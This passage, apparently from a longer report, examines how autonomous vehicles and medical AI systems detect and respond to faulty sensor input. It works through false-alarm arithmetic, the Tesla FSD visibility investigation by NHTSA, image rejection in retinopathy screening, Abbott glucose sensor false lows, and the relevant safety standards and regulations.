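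Engineers setting a fixed FTTI must also decide when a hazard begins, and Jones and colleagues report that this is currently a subjective judgement. They propose a hazard score from 0 to 100, calculated from distance, relative speed, visibility and other factors. Engineers inject a fault and measure how long the score takes to pass a threshold. This makes the measurement repeatable, but engineers still have to choose the threshold.

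*Behavior Trees in Functional Safety Supervisors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports tests in which a vehicle's safety monitor correctly identified injected faults 94% of the time on average, counting any detection later than 0.5 seconds as a miss. Detection could take longer when an anomaly developed slowly into a hazard. In one test, the vehicle came to a stop 1.07 seconds after detection. A vehicle braking at 6 m/s² can stop that quickly only from about 23 km/h or less, so we can infer little from this result about motorway driving.

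### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose one camera frame in 10,000 is faulty, and a detector catches 99% of the faulty frames but wrongly flags 0.1% of the good ones. In a million frames, it flags 99 of the 100 faulty frames and about 1,000 of the 999,900 good ones. Only 99 of the 1,099 alarms, or 9%, are real. At 30 frames per second, the detector raises 1.8 false alarms a minute, and a car that braked for each of them would endanger the traffic behind it.

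In general, if a share p of frames is faulty, and the detector flags a share s of the faulty frames and a share f of the good ones, the share of alarms that are real is

sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

Catching every faulty frame would barely change the share of alarms that are real. To make half the alarms real, the designers would have to cut the false alarm rate tenfold, to about one false alarm per 10,000 good frames.

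The same arithmetic applies to diagnoses. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) evaluated Google's AI for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. For severe disease, the AI had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4%. Only 3.7% of the patients with readable images had severe disease, so 50.7% of the AI's positive results for it were correct.

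### Waiting for more frames

Requiring several flagged frames in a row before raising an alarm removes isolated false alarms but delays real ones. How many false alarms it removes depends on whether errors in successive frames are independent. They often aren't, because a cause such as low sun is still there in the next frame, a thirtieth of a second later. The last column below assumes that a false alarm has a 90% chance of recurring in the next frame. Both columns assume that the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of good frames overall, and count an unbroken run of flagged frames as one alarm.

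| Bad frames required | Delay | Distance at 25 m/s | False alarms per hour, independent frames | False alarms per hour, related frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 s | 0.8 m | 108 | 10.8 |
| 3 | 0.1 s | 2.5 m | 0.0001 | 8.7 |
| 15 | 0.5 s | 12.5 m | Practically none | 2.5 |
| 30 | 1 s | 25 m | Practically none | 0.5 |

If frames were independent, waiting for three would be enough, with one false alarm in about a year of non-stop driving. When frames are related, even waiting a full second leaves one false alarm every two hours. Missed faults are related too, because a detector that doesn't recognise slight condensation in one frame will probably miss it in the next.

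In their tests on Apollo, Antonante and colleagues found that using two moments in time instead of one raised the best precision in identifying faulty outputs from about 90% to 97%. But it lowered the basic rules' accuracy at detecting whether anything was wrong from 89.1% to 85.3%. The extra tests may have given those rules more chances to raise a false alarm. More frames also would not have closed the gap in the deer alarm described earlier, because the missed detections continued for several metres.

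Another drawback of requiring an unbroken run is that each missed frame restarts the count. Even a detector that independently catches 99% of faulty frames flags 15 in a row only 86% of the time. Car software can use a counter instead, a method that MathWorks' *Diagnostic Service Component* calls counter-based debouncing. If the counter rises by one for each frame flagged as bad and falls by one for each frame passed as good, a single miss delays the alarm by only two frames.

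### What the car can do

A car can ignore a faulty sensor only if it can identify that sensor and drive without it. The BMW system has two channels, each with its own sensors, computers, brakes and steering. Every control unit involved in switching between them is in one of four states: initialising, ready, active or passive. A unit that diagnoses a failure turns passive, and the others deactivate its channel and activate the backup. They do the same if a unit stops communicating.

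Schmid and colleagues checked this switching logic with software that explores the states a system can reach, and found design errors that they say other analyses would have missed. The check doesn't cover the diagnosis that triggers the switch. An undetected failure in the main channel still leads directly to a loss of control, so a subtle input error could leave the faulty channel in control. The design also assumes that whatever disables one channel won't disable the other, but strong light might disable both.

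Slowing down requires less certainty about the cause of a fault. Halving the speed from 25 to 12.5 metres per second cuts the braking distance from 52 to 13 metres. The BMW system must slow down after switching to the backup. The lower speed reduces the risk, so the backup can meet a less demanding safety level than the main channel.

A safe stop needs working brakes and steering, and enough sensing to find a place to stop. Stopping in a motorway lane exposes the car to traffic from behind, but reaching the hard shoulder may require crossing a lane that the faulty sensor was supposed to monitor.

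A car can hand over control only to a person who is ready to drive. After a failure, the BMW system asks the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond within a set time, the car starts an emergency manoeuvre, such as braking.

### How quickly can a driver take over?

*Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018) describes fault injection in openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system. The faults led to 1,316 hazardous situations, such as following too closely or leaving the lane. In 402 (30.5%), the system gave no alert. In the rest, the alert came an average of 2.71 to 6.08 seconds before the hazard, depending on the experiment. The study compares these times with drivers' average reaction time to visual warnings, which is about 1.8 seconds.

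The comparison suggests that many alerts came early enough for an attentive driver, but sometimes only just. A driver who takes the average 1.8 seconds to react has 0.9 of the 2.71 seconds left. That may be enough to steer back into the lane, but stopping from 25 metres per second takes 4.2 seconds. A driver who has been looking elsewhere must also work out what is happening before reacting. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for relying on a handover, and some hazards produced no alert at all. A later section describes Tesla crashes in which warnings came late.

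### Repeating a measurement

A clinic can often repeat a measurement, which a moving car can't do. *A deep learning system for detecting diabetic retinopathy across the disease spectrum* describes software that checked photographs of the retina while the patient was still at the camera. It judged 1,487 (28.7%) of 5,176 photographs of 1,294 people over 65 to be low quality. Staff retook each of these once, and 71.6% of the new photographs were adequate. With the replacements, the AI's sensitivity for mild disease rose from 78.5% to 87.6%.

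The team allowed only one retake because the flash makes the pupil contract, which spoils later photographs. A retake also can't help if the cause, such as a cataract or a camera fault, is still there. The Chinese laboratory that measured the urine sample twice got the same wrong value both times.

### Google's eye screening in Thailand

In a Google field study, *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used the company's AI for diabetic retinopathy. They found that the model rejected many images because it required higher image quality than the clinics could consistently achieve.

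MIT Technology Review described the consequences in *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients to screen and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses normally sent photographs to a specialist elsewhere, and a result could take ten weeks. The AI could give a result in under ten minutes, but its designers had set it to reject poor images to protect its accuracy. The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images.

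Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those without a car or time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they believed a rejected image showed a healthy eye, and some spent time retaking or editing images. Slow internet connections added delays. One nurse said a clinic had screened only ten patients in its first two hours.

*A “Do No Harm” Novel Safety Checklist and Research Approach* repeats the figure of over 20% and concludes that the tool reduced the quality of care. The observations and interviews support only the narrower conclusion that refusals burdened patients and staff. They did not measure how many people lost sight or received treatment sooner. The share of affected patients can also differ from the share of rejected images. If one image in five is rejected and each patient has one image per eye, 20% of patients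 are affected when both images are always rejected together, and 36% when the rejections are independent.

### What later deployments changed

After the fieldwork, Google's team worked with Thai staff on new procedures, such as letting nurses use their own judgement in borderline cases. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger Thai study in which retina specialists also reviewed every image. It reports results for 7,651 patients screened at nine clinics between December 2018 and March 2020. The AI's sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the specialists, so the human check also missed cases.

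The clinics referred 31.5% of the patients, but this figure combines eye disease, poor vision and unreadable images. In a commentary on the study, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, Yuan and Lee (2022) note that slow internet and problems with cameras and operators still had no validated solutions.

In the Indian programme that Brant and colleagues evaluated, staff took up to three photographs of each eye. If all were unreadable, they used drops to widen the pupil and tried again. The AI still classed 20.9% of a sample of 4,537 images as unreadable, about the same share as in Thailand. Human graders classed 13.1% as unreadable, so the AI rejected at least 351 images that people could read. Among patients over 60, 32.5% of images were unreadable.

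The main improvement was in what happened to the patients. The programme referred anyone with an unreadable image of either eye, and every patient in the sample with confirmed severe disease got a referral. This result is encouraging, but the sample included only images on which three graders agreed, which may have excluded difficult cases. Brant and colleagues say the quality threshold deliberately favours accuracy and that each institution could adjust it.

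### Refusing or answering with a warning

*Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025) compared two retinopathy systems on 1,716 patients at a German diabetes clinic that did not use pupil-widening drops. IDx-DR refused to assess 438 patients because of image quality. RetCAD flagged poor images from 120 patients but still gave each a disease score.

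IDx-DR's sensitivity for moderate or severe disease was 90.2% among patients it could assess. It fell to 52.7% when the team included all patients and counted those without a result as undetected. But a clinic can refer these patients to an eye doctor. The team calculated what would happen if the clinic did so, and also referred everyone without the necessary photographs:

| System | Patients referred | Severe cases missed, out of 134 |
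|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | 900 | 2 |
| RetCAD, standard threshold | 369 | 13 |
| RetCAD, lower threshold | 766 | 2 |

With the lower threshold, RetCAD missed no more of the severe cases than IDx-DR did and referred fewer patients, even though it gave results for poor-quality images. However, the team chose that threshold using the same patients, so RetCAD might do worse on others.

Accepting nearly every image has its own risk. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* describes an Indian trial in which the AI accepted 99.5% of 686 eyes, while human graders found 50 unreadable. The AI rejected none of the 21 unreadable eyes that had cataracts. Rejecting these images would have sent the patients to a doctor who could find the cataract.

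A clinic should not treat an unreadable image as a healthy result. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* reports the next screening results for 3,567 people whose first images were unreadable. Of these people, 61.6% had no retinopathy, 10.0% had it, and 28.4% still had unreadable images.

### Which error costs more?

A system can act on bad data or refuse good data. If an alarm has a probability p of being real, a response is worthwhile when the harm it would prevent, H, outweighs its cost when the data are good, c:

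p > c / (c + H)

The 9% figure from the false alarm example shows how much the costs matter. The costs below are invented, and only their ratios affect the result.

| Response | Cost if the data are good | Harm prevented if they are bad | Worthwhile if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retake a photograph | 1 | 200 | 0.5% |
| Send the patient to another clinic | 20 | 200 | 9.1% |
| Slow the car slightly | 1 | 30 | 3.2% |
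| Make an emergency stop | 20 | 100 | 16.7% |

At 9%, the clinic should retake the photograph and the car should slow down but not make an emergency stop. The car can collect more evidence while it slows, and stop if the alarm persists. Sending a patient to another clinic is a borderline case, so a strict quality threshold can suit a clinic with an eye doctor next door but fail in rural Thailand.

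The moving car has the harder problem because rejecting data doesn't stop the car. It still has to steer and brake with whatever information remains, and at motorway speed it travels 25 metres for every second it hesitates. A patient at a screening camera can usually wait a minute for another image, but some medical measurements are harder to repeat. A suspected stroke leaves little time for a second scan, and repeating a CT scan means another dose of radiation.

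A parked car, by contrast, can refuse to begin automated driving with little consequence. One of the BMW system's safety goals is that automated driving must not start unless every component reports that it is ready. A false alarm at that point means the driver has to drive or the journey starts late.

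## What have investigations and recalls shown, and what do the rules require?

US regulators are investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software can recognise the loss of usable camera images early enough to warn the driver. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it and take over when necessary. It detects the road ahead with cameras alone, so it has no LiDAR or radar to fall back on.

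### The Tesla investigation

In October 2024, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation (PE24031) of about 2.4 million Tesla vehicles with Full Self-Driving (FSD). NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes that happened in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust while FSD was engaged. In one of them, the car struck and killed a pedestrian.

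On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. By then it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. It had also narrowed the alleged problem from FSD not reacting appropriately to reduced visibility, as stated in 2024, to FSD's degradation detection system failing to recognise impaired camera vision or properly warn the driver.

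NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the closing summary of the first stage, reports that in the crashes reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

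NHTSA has not published how many seconds of warning each driver had. If an alert came one second before impact, a car travelling at 25 metres per second would be 25 metres from the obstacle. A driver with the average reaction time of 1.8 seconds would hit it before touching the brake.

#### Glare is not a broken camera

These crashes are indirect evidence about sensor faults, because glare, fog and dust are conditions outside the vehicle and nothing in the agency's summaries suggests the cameras were broken. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) defines reduced visibility as circumstances the vehicle cannot clear. It notes that wipers may clear ordinary rain, headlights may overcome darkness, and adjusting the exposure may compensate for light shining into the camera.

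The case is still relevant to sensor faults because the same software would probably have to recognise some of them. If it fails to detect fog, there is little reason to trust it to detect condensation behind a lens, which looks similar. But the crashes provide no evidence about how often condensation occurs, or about faults that leave the picture sharp, such as a tilted camera.

#### What the update might have changed

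Tesla introduced the degradation detection system when it began to drop radar in mid-2021. The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and started work on an update the next day.

Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Those three might still have happened, since an earlier warning can still come too late, and the update would apparently not have changed the other six. In the opening summary of the second stage, published under the same title, NHTSA extends its concerns to the updated system and plans to analyse six more recent incidents. When it opened that stage, the agency did not know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had it.

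Nine is probably an undercount. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. Calculating a crash rate would also require the distance driven in glare, fog and dust. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but those totals would not show how many miles were driven in these conditions.

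#### Tesla's position

Much of Tesla's defence is confidential. The company has said publicly that its "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation from glare. Raw sensor data can hold more levels of brightness than a processed picture, so a model that uses them may recover detail in a bright area, but it can't recover detail from pixels that have reached their maximum value. NHTSA has asked for the tests behind the claim and a list of the cars that have the feature.

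Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has also defended the removal of radar. According to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026), Musk conceded in private messages that high-resolution radar would improve on cameras alone, but said that none existed at the time and that ordinary radar added more noise than information. His argument has some merit because radar has errors of its own, such as ghost targets, but sun glare does not blind radar as it can a camera.

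#### The July 2026 request

The information request of 2 July 2026 contains 24 numbered items. Several concern the trade-offs described in the previous section:

- Tesla must state the time between an obscurity coming into view and the software recognising it, and the time from there to the alert and to disengagement.
- For two versions of the detection software, it must give the numbers of true and false alarms, the thresholds, and how many training examples showed fog, glare or dust.
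- It must describe changes since April 2023 that reduced false braking in poor visibility, and say whether they caused the software to miss more real cases.
- It must explain why, in 2024, it changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime.

There is no public evidence yet for either of two possible explanations for some late warnings. If Tesla raised a threshold to stop cars braking for harmless haze, the same change could have delayed warnings. Using a yellow message instead of a chime would add to the delay, because a driver who isn't looking at the screen would miss the message.

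NHTSA also asked about 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk, including one that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Based on the circumstances of the nine crashes, the agency thinks drivers may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they had to intervene.

NHTSA considers an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us" relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. Electrek expects the document to show that Tesla knew radar would have caught what the cameras missed, but this is a guess from the title, and Electrek acknowledges that it does not know the contents.

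Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, and failing to respond could bring penalties of up to $27,874 a day. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight items, including those on the radar document, photon counting, the individual crashes and false braking. Answers about detection times, the alert's colour and the software's error counts were still due in August.

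An NHTSA engineering analysis can end with the case closed or with a recall. If the agency finds a safety defect and Tesla does not recall the cars, a panel would consider whether the agency should force a recall, according to Marquette (2026) in *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*.

### False low readings from Abbott's glucose sensors

In November 2025, Abbott warned users of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors that some could give falsely low readings for an extended period. Abbott traced the problem to one production line and said it had fixed the cause. The action covered about three million sensors in the United States, roughly half of which had already expired or been used. Abbott called it a correction, which US rules treat as a type of recall.

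The company had received 736 reports worldwide of severe adverse events possibly linked to the fault, 57 of them in the United States, and seven reports of deaths, none in the United States. These reports do not prove that the sensor caused the harm. Dividing 736 by three million would not give a failure rate either, because the three million figure covers only the United States. The American figures give about 38 reports per million sensors used or expired, but many wrong readings cause no reported injury.

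A false low is harmful because a person who believes it eats sugar or skips insulin, which raises a glucose level that is already normal or high. Unlike the short-lived compression lows described earlier, false lows from a manufacturing fault can persist for much of the two weeks that a person wears a sensor.

Some insulin pumps adjust the dose automatically using readings from the Libre 3 Plus. Suppose a patient's glucose is 190 milligrams per decilitre, but the sensor reads 60, so the pump stops delivering the usual one unit of insulin an hour. If one unit lowers this patient's glucose by 50, four hours without insulin will eventually leave it about 200 higher than it would have been. A prolonged lack of insulin can also cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Designers can limit the harm by capping how long a pump may stop delivery based only on sensor readings.

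The error arose in the sensor, before any dosing software received the data, so no learned model caused it. Most commercial pumps predict glucose with explicit equations rather than a trained neural network, but a neural network would have received the same plausible, false number. A finger-prick test measures glucose in the blood itself and provides the independent comparison that the pump lacks.

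### What studies of medical recalls found

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, JAMA Health Forum, 2025) examined 950 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised. Sixty of them (about 6%) had 182 recalls between them. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause, ahead of delays and loss of function. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

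The team linked the recalls to a lack of clinical testing before sale. Such testing could expose a model that performs badly on real patients, but not a production fault that begins two years later. The category of diagnostic or measurement errors includes both kinds of problem. A wrong measurement may come from a detector, ordinary software or the learned model, and many AI-enabled devices are whole scanners in which AI performs one of many tasks.

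*More than algorithms* (2023), by Lyell, Wang and colleagues, examined 266 safety reports about machine learning devices in the FDA's database of adverse events. Problems with the data going into the device contributed to 82% of the events. This supports the view that input errors matter in practice, but it doesn't measure how often they occur, because some are easier to notice than others. A poor image that makes a device reject an examination is easy to notice and report, while a slightly wrong image that produces a believable diagnosis may never be reported.

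### Can incident records separate an input fault from a model error?

Investigators can seldom tell whether an error came from the input or the model. To do so, they need the input as the model received it, the model's output, and an independent record of what was really there. If the input accurately recorded the scene or the patient and the output was wrong, the model failed. If the input was wrong, investigators can correct it and rerun the same version of the model. A correct output the second time suggests that the input caused the error.

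Most databases hold short descriptions written after the event, usually by someone who saw only the result. A hospital may report that a device gave an incorrect reading without knowing why. A workshop may find a car's camera working normally because a loose connector has made contact again.

NHTSA can demand more. For each Tesla crash, it requested in July the video, the messages on the car's internal network, the software version and every visibility alert during the drive. With those records, the agency could compare the video with the alerts frame by frame.

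Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla sought permanent secrecy for its marked answers, arguing that competitors could use them to improve their own technology and that "nefarious actors" could use them against its brand. Its 2025 request of the same title concerned data on 22 reported incidents, and its 2026 request concerned data on eight. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) states that another Tesla response has no public version.

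In April 2026, a federal court largely supported this secrecy. Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) describes a case in which the Washington Post sought Tesla's crash records. The judge found that crash descriptions and hardware and software versions were confidential. Researchers would need this information to link a crash to a camera type or a software update. However, the judge found that NHTSA had not shown any harm from releasing data on the conditions Tesla designed the system for.

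The gap also affects newer cases. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes Teslas that were standing still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons. A phantom obstacle, a failed sensor or a deliberate safe stop could each explain a stationary car, and each would need a different remedy. A letter from Senator Markey's office (June 2026) cites a Reuters investigation of Tesla's safety statistics as evidence of dangerous gaps in NHTSA's data collection.

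### ISO 26262 and ISO 21448

Possenti and colleagues place hardware, calibration and software faults under one car safety standard, ISO 26262, and interference from the surroundings under another, ISO 21448. The Tesla crashes therefore fall under ISO 21448. A cracked lens that fogs up involves both standards, and a carmaker that assigns them to separate teams could miss the combination of crack and fog.

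ISO 26262 begins with the hazard. Engineers rate how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and how easily the driver could prevent it. The ratings give a safety level from A to D, with D the strictest. For random failures of electronic parts, one of the measures is

covered share = 1 − (rate of dangerous faults without protection) / (rate of all safety-related faults)

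At level D, the target is at least 99% coverage, and the whole function should fail dangerously less than 10 times per billion hours. If a camera's electronics develop 1,000 safety-related faults per billion hours, 99% coverage still leaves 10. The camera alone would then reach the limit for the whole function, which also includes the computer and the brakes.

The result depends on an accurate estimate of the share of faults the diagnostics catch. If a check is assumed to find 99% of faults but misses the subtle ones and finds only 90%, the rate of undetected faults is ten times as high as calculated. The calculation excludes problems such as a bent bracket or a wrong calibration file. The standard deals with design and production mistakes by requiring certain working methods, reviews and tests, without assigning them a failure rate.

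Under ISO 21448, which has no equivalent table of failure rates, developers list conditions that could trigger a dangerous response, such as low sun. They test known conditions and search for unknown ones. They also choose an acceptable level of risk and must argue that the car meets it. If they accept one dangerous event per 10 million hours, they would need about 30 million hours without one to show this with 95% confidence from driving alone. They therefore usually combine road driving with simulation and tests of chosen conditions.

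Both standards are voluntary, although carmakers' contracts often require suppliers to follow them. The newer ISO/PAS 8800, which adds guidance on AI in vehicles, is also voluntary.

### Binding law for vehicles

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles and do not need approval before selling a system like FSD. They must recall vehicles with a safety defect, which by law can be a defect in performance as well as in a part. NHTSA can therefore seek a recall over software that fails in glare, even if every camera meets its specification.

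A US standard for automatic emergency braking, adopted in 2024, requires the system to check continuously for malfunctions, including those caused only by an obstructed sensor, and to alert the driver with a warning light. When it adopted the rule, NHTSA gave most carmakers until September 2029 to comply. In the agency's radar tests described earlier, not every production car gave such a warning. The rule does not cover automated steering, so it would not settle the questions about FSD.

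UN Regulation 157 binds carmakers in the EU and other places that apply it, but not in the United States. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane and allow the driver to stop watching the road. The system must check itself for failures and confirm its performance at all times, for example by showing after each start that it has detected an object at its declared range. The manufacturer must also provide evidence that wear and ageing will not reduce the sensors' performance below the required minimum during the vehicle's life. Little research exists on how often sensors fail after sale, so that evidence has to come largely from the manufacturer's own tests.

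### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its surroundings. It lists backup and fail-safe plans as possible measures. The Act sets no limit on how much accuracy a model may lose when a sensor fails, so what the requirement means in practice will depend on technical standards and the bodies that assess products.

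Other articles require high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, which can provide evidence that investigators tend to lack. Organisations that use these systems must generally store the logs for at least six months. A hospital that controls the input data must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. It would find it hard to show that it had met this duty if its data feed was losing troponin results without anyone being alerted.

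These duties do not apply yet because an amendment postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as AI that triages emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including medical devices that need an outside assessment. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed to take medical devices out of the Act's direct requirements.

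Vehicles already have such special treatment. Article 15 does not apply to them directly, but the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under the existing vehicle approval laws. The AI Act therefore places no general duty on carmakers to make a perception model resilient to a faulty camera, and any such duty has to come from vehicle law.

During the postponement, medical devices remain subject to the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which already requires manufacturers of devices with software to reduce, as far as possible, the risks that follow from a single fault. This requirement covers a broken detector inside the device, but it is less clear how far it applies when the device is software that reads from a hospital's database and the fault is in the database.

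### FDA requirements

US law requires medical device manufacturers to report, usually within 30 days, any death or serious injury that a device may have caused and any malfunction that could cause one if it happened again. Hospitals have reporting duties too, but all of these duties depend on someone suspecting the device.

Binding FDA rules set accuracy limits for glucose sensors that send readings to insulin pumps. In the study that supports authorisation, a sensor may never read below 70 milligrams per decilitre when the true blood glucose is above 180. The rule is meant to prevent dangerous false lows, but a study can miss rare faults. If one sensor in a thousand is faulty, a study of 300 sensors has a 74% chance of including no faulty ones. The study also cannot detect manufacturing faults that begin after it ends.

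The FDA's expectations on monitoring AI have less legal force. Its draft guidance from January 2025 recommends that manufacturers plan how to detect and respond to changes in a device's inputs and performance after sale, but guidance does not bind them. The FDA can, however, require monitoring as a condition of authorising a particular device or type of device. Many models that hospitals build for their own use never go through authorisation, so the hospital decides whether anyone checks their inputs.

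| Rule | Legal force | What it asks about input errors |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Voluntary | Control malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary | Find and reduce dangerous limits of working equipment |
| US vehicle defect law | Binding | Recall vehicles with a safety defect |
| US emergency braking standard | Binding from its compliance date | Detect malfunctions and blocked sensors, and warn the driver |
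| UN Regulation 157 | Binding in the EU, not in the US | Continuous self-checks and evidence on sensor ageing |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding from 2027 or 2028, only indirectly for vehicles | Resilience to errors and faults |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Binding | Reduce the risks from a single fault |
| FDA rules on reporting and glucose sensors | Binding | Report harm, and meet accuracy limits before sale |
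| FDA draft guidance on AI devices | Not binding | Plan to monitor inputs and performance |
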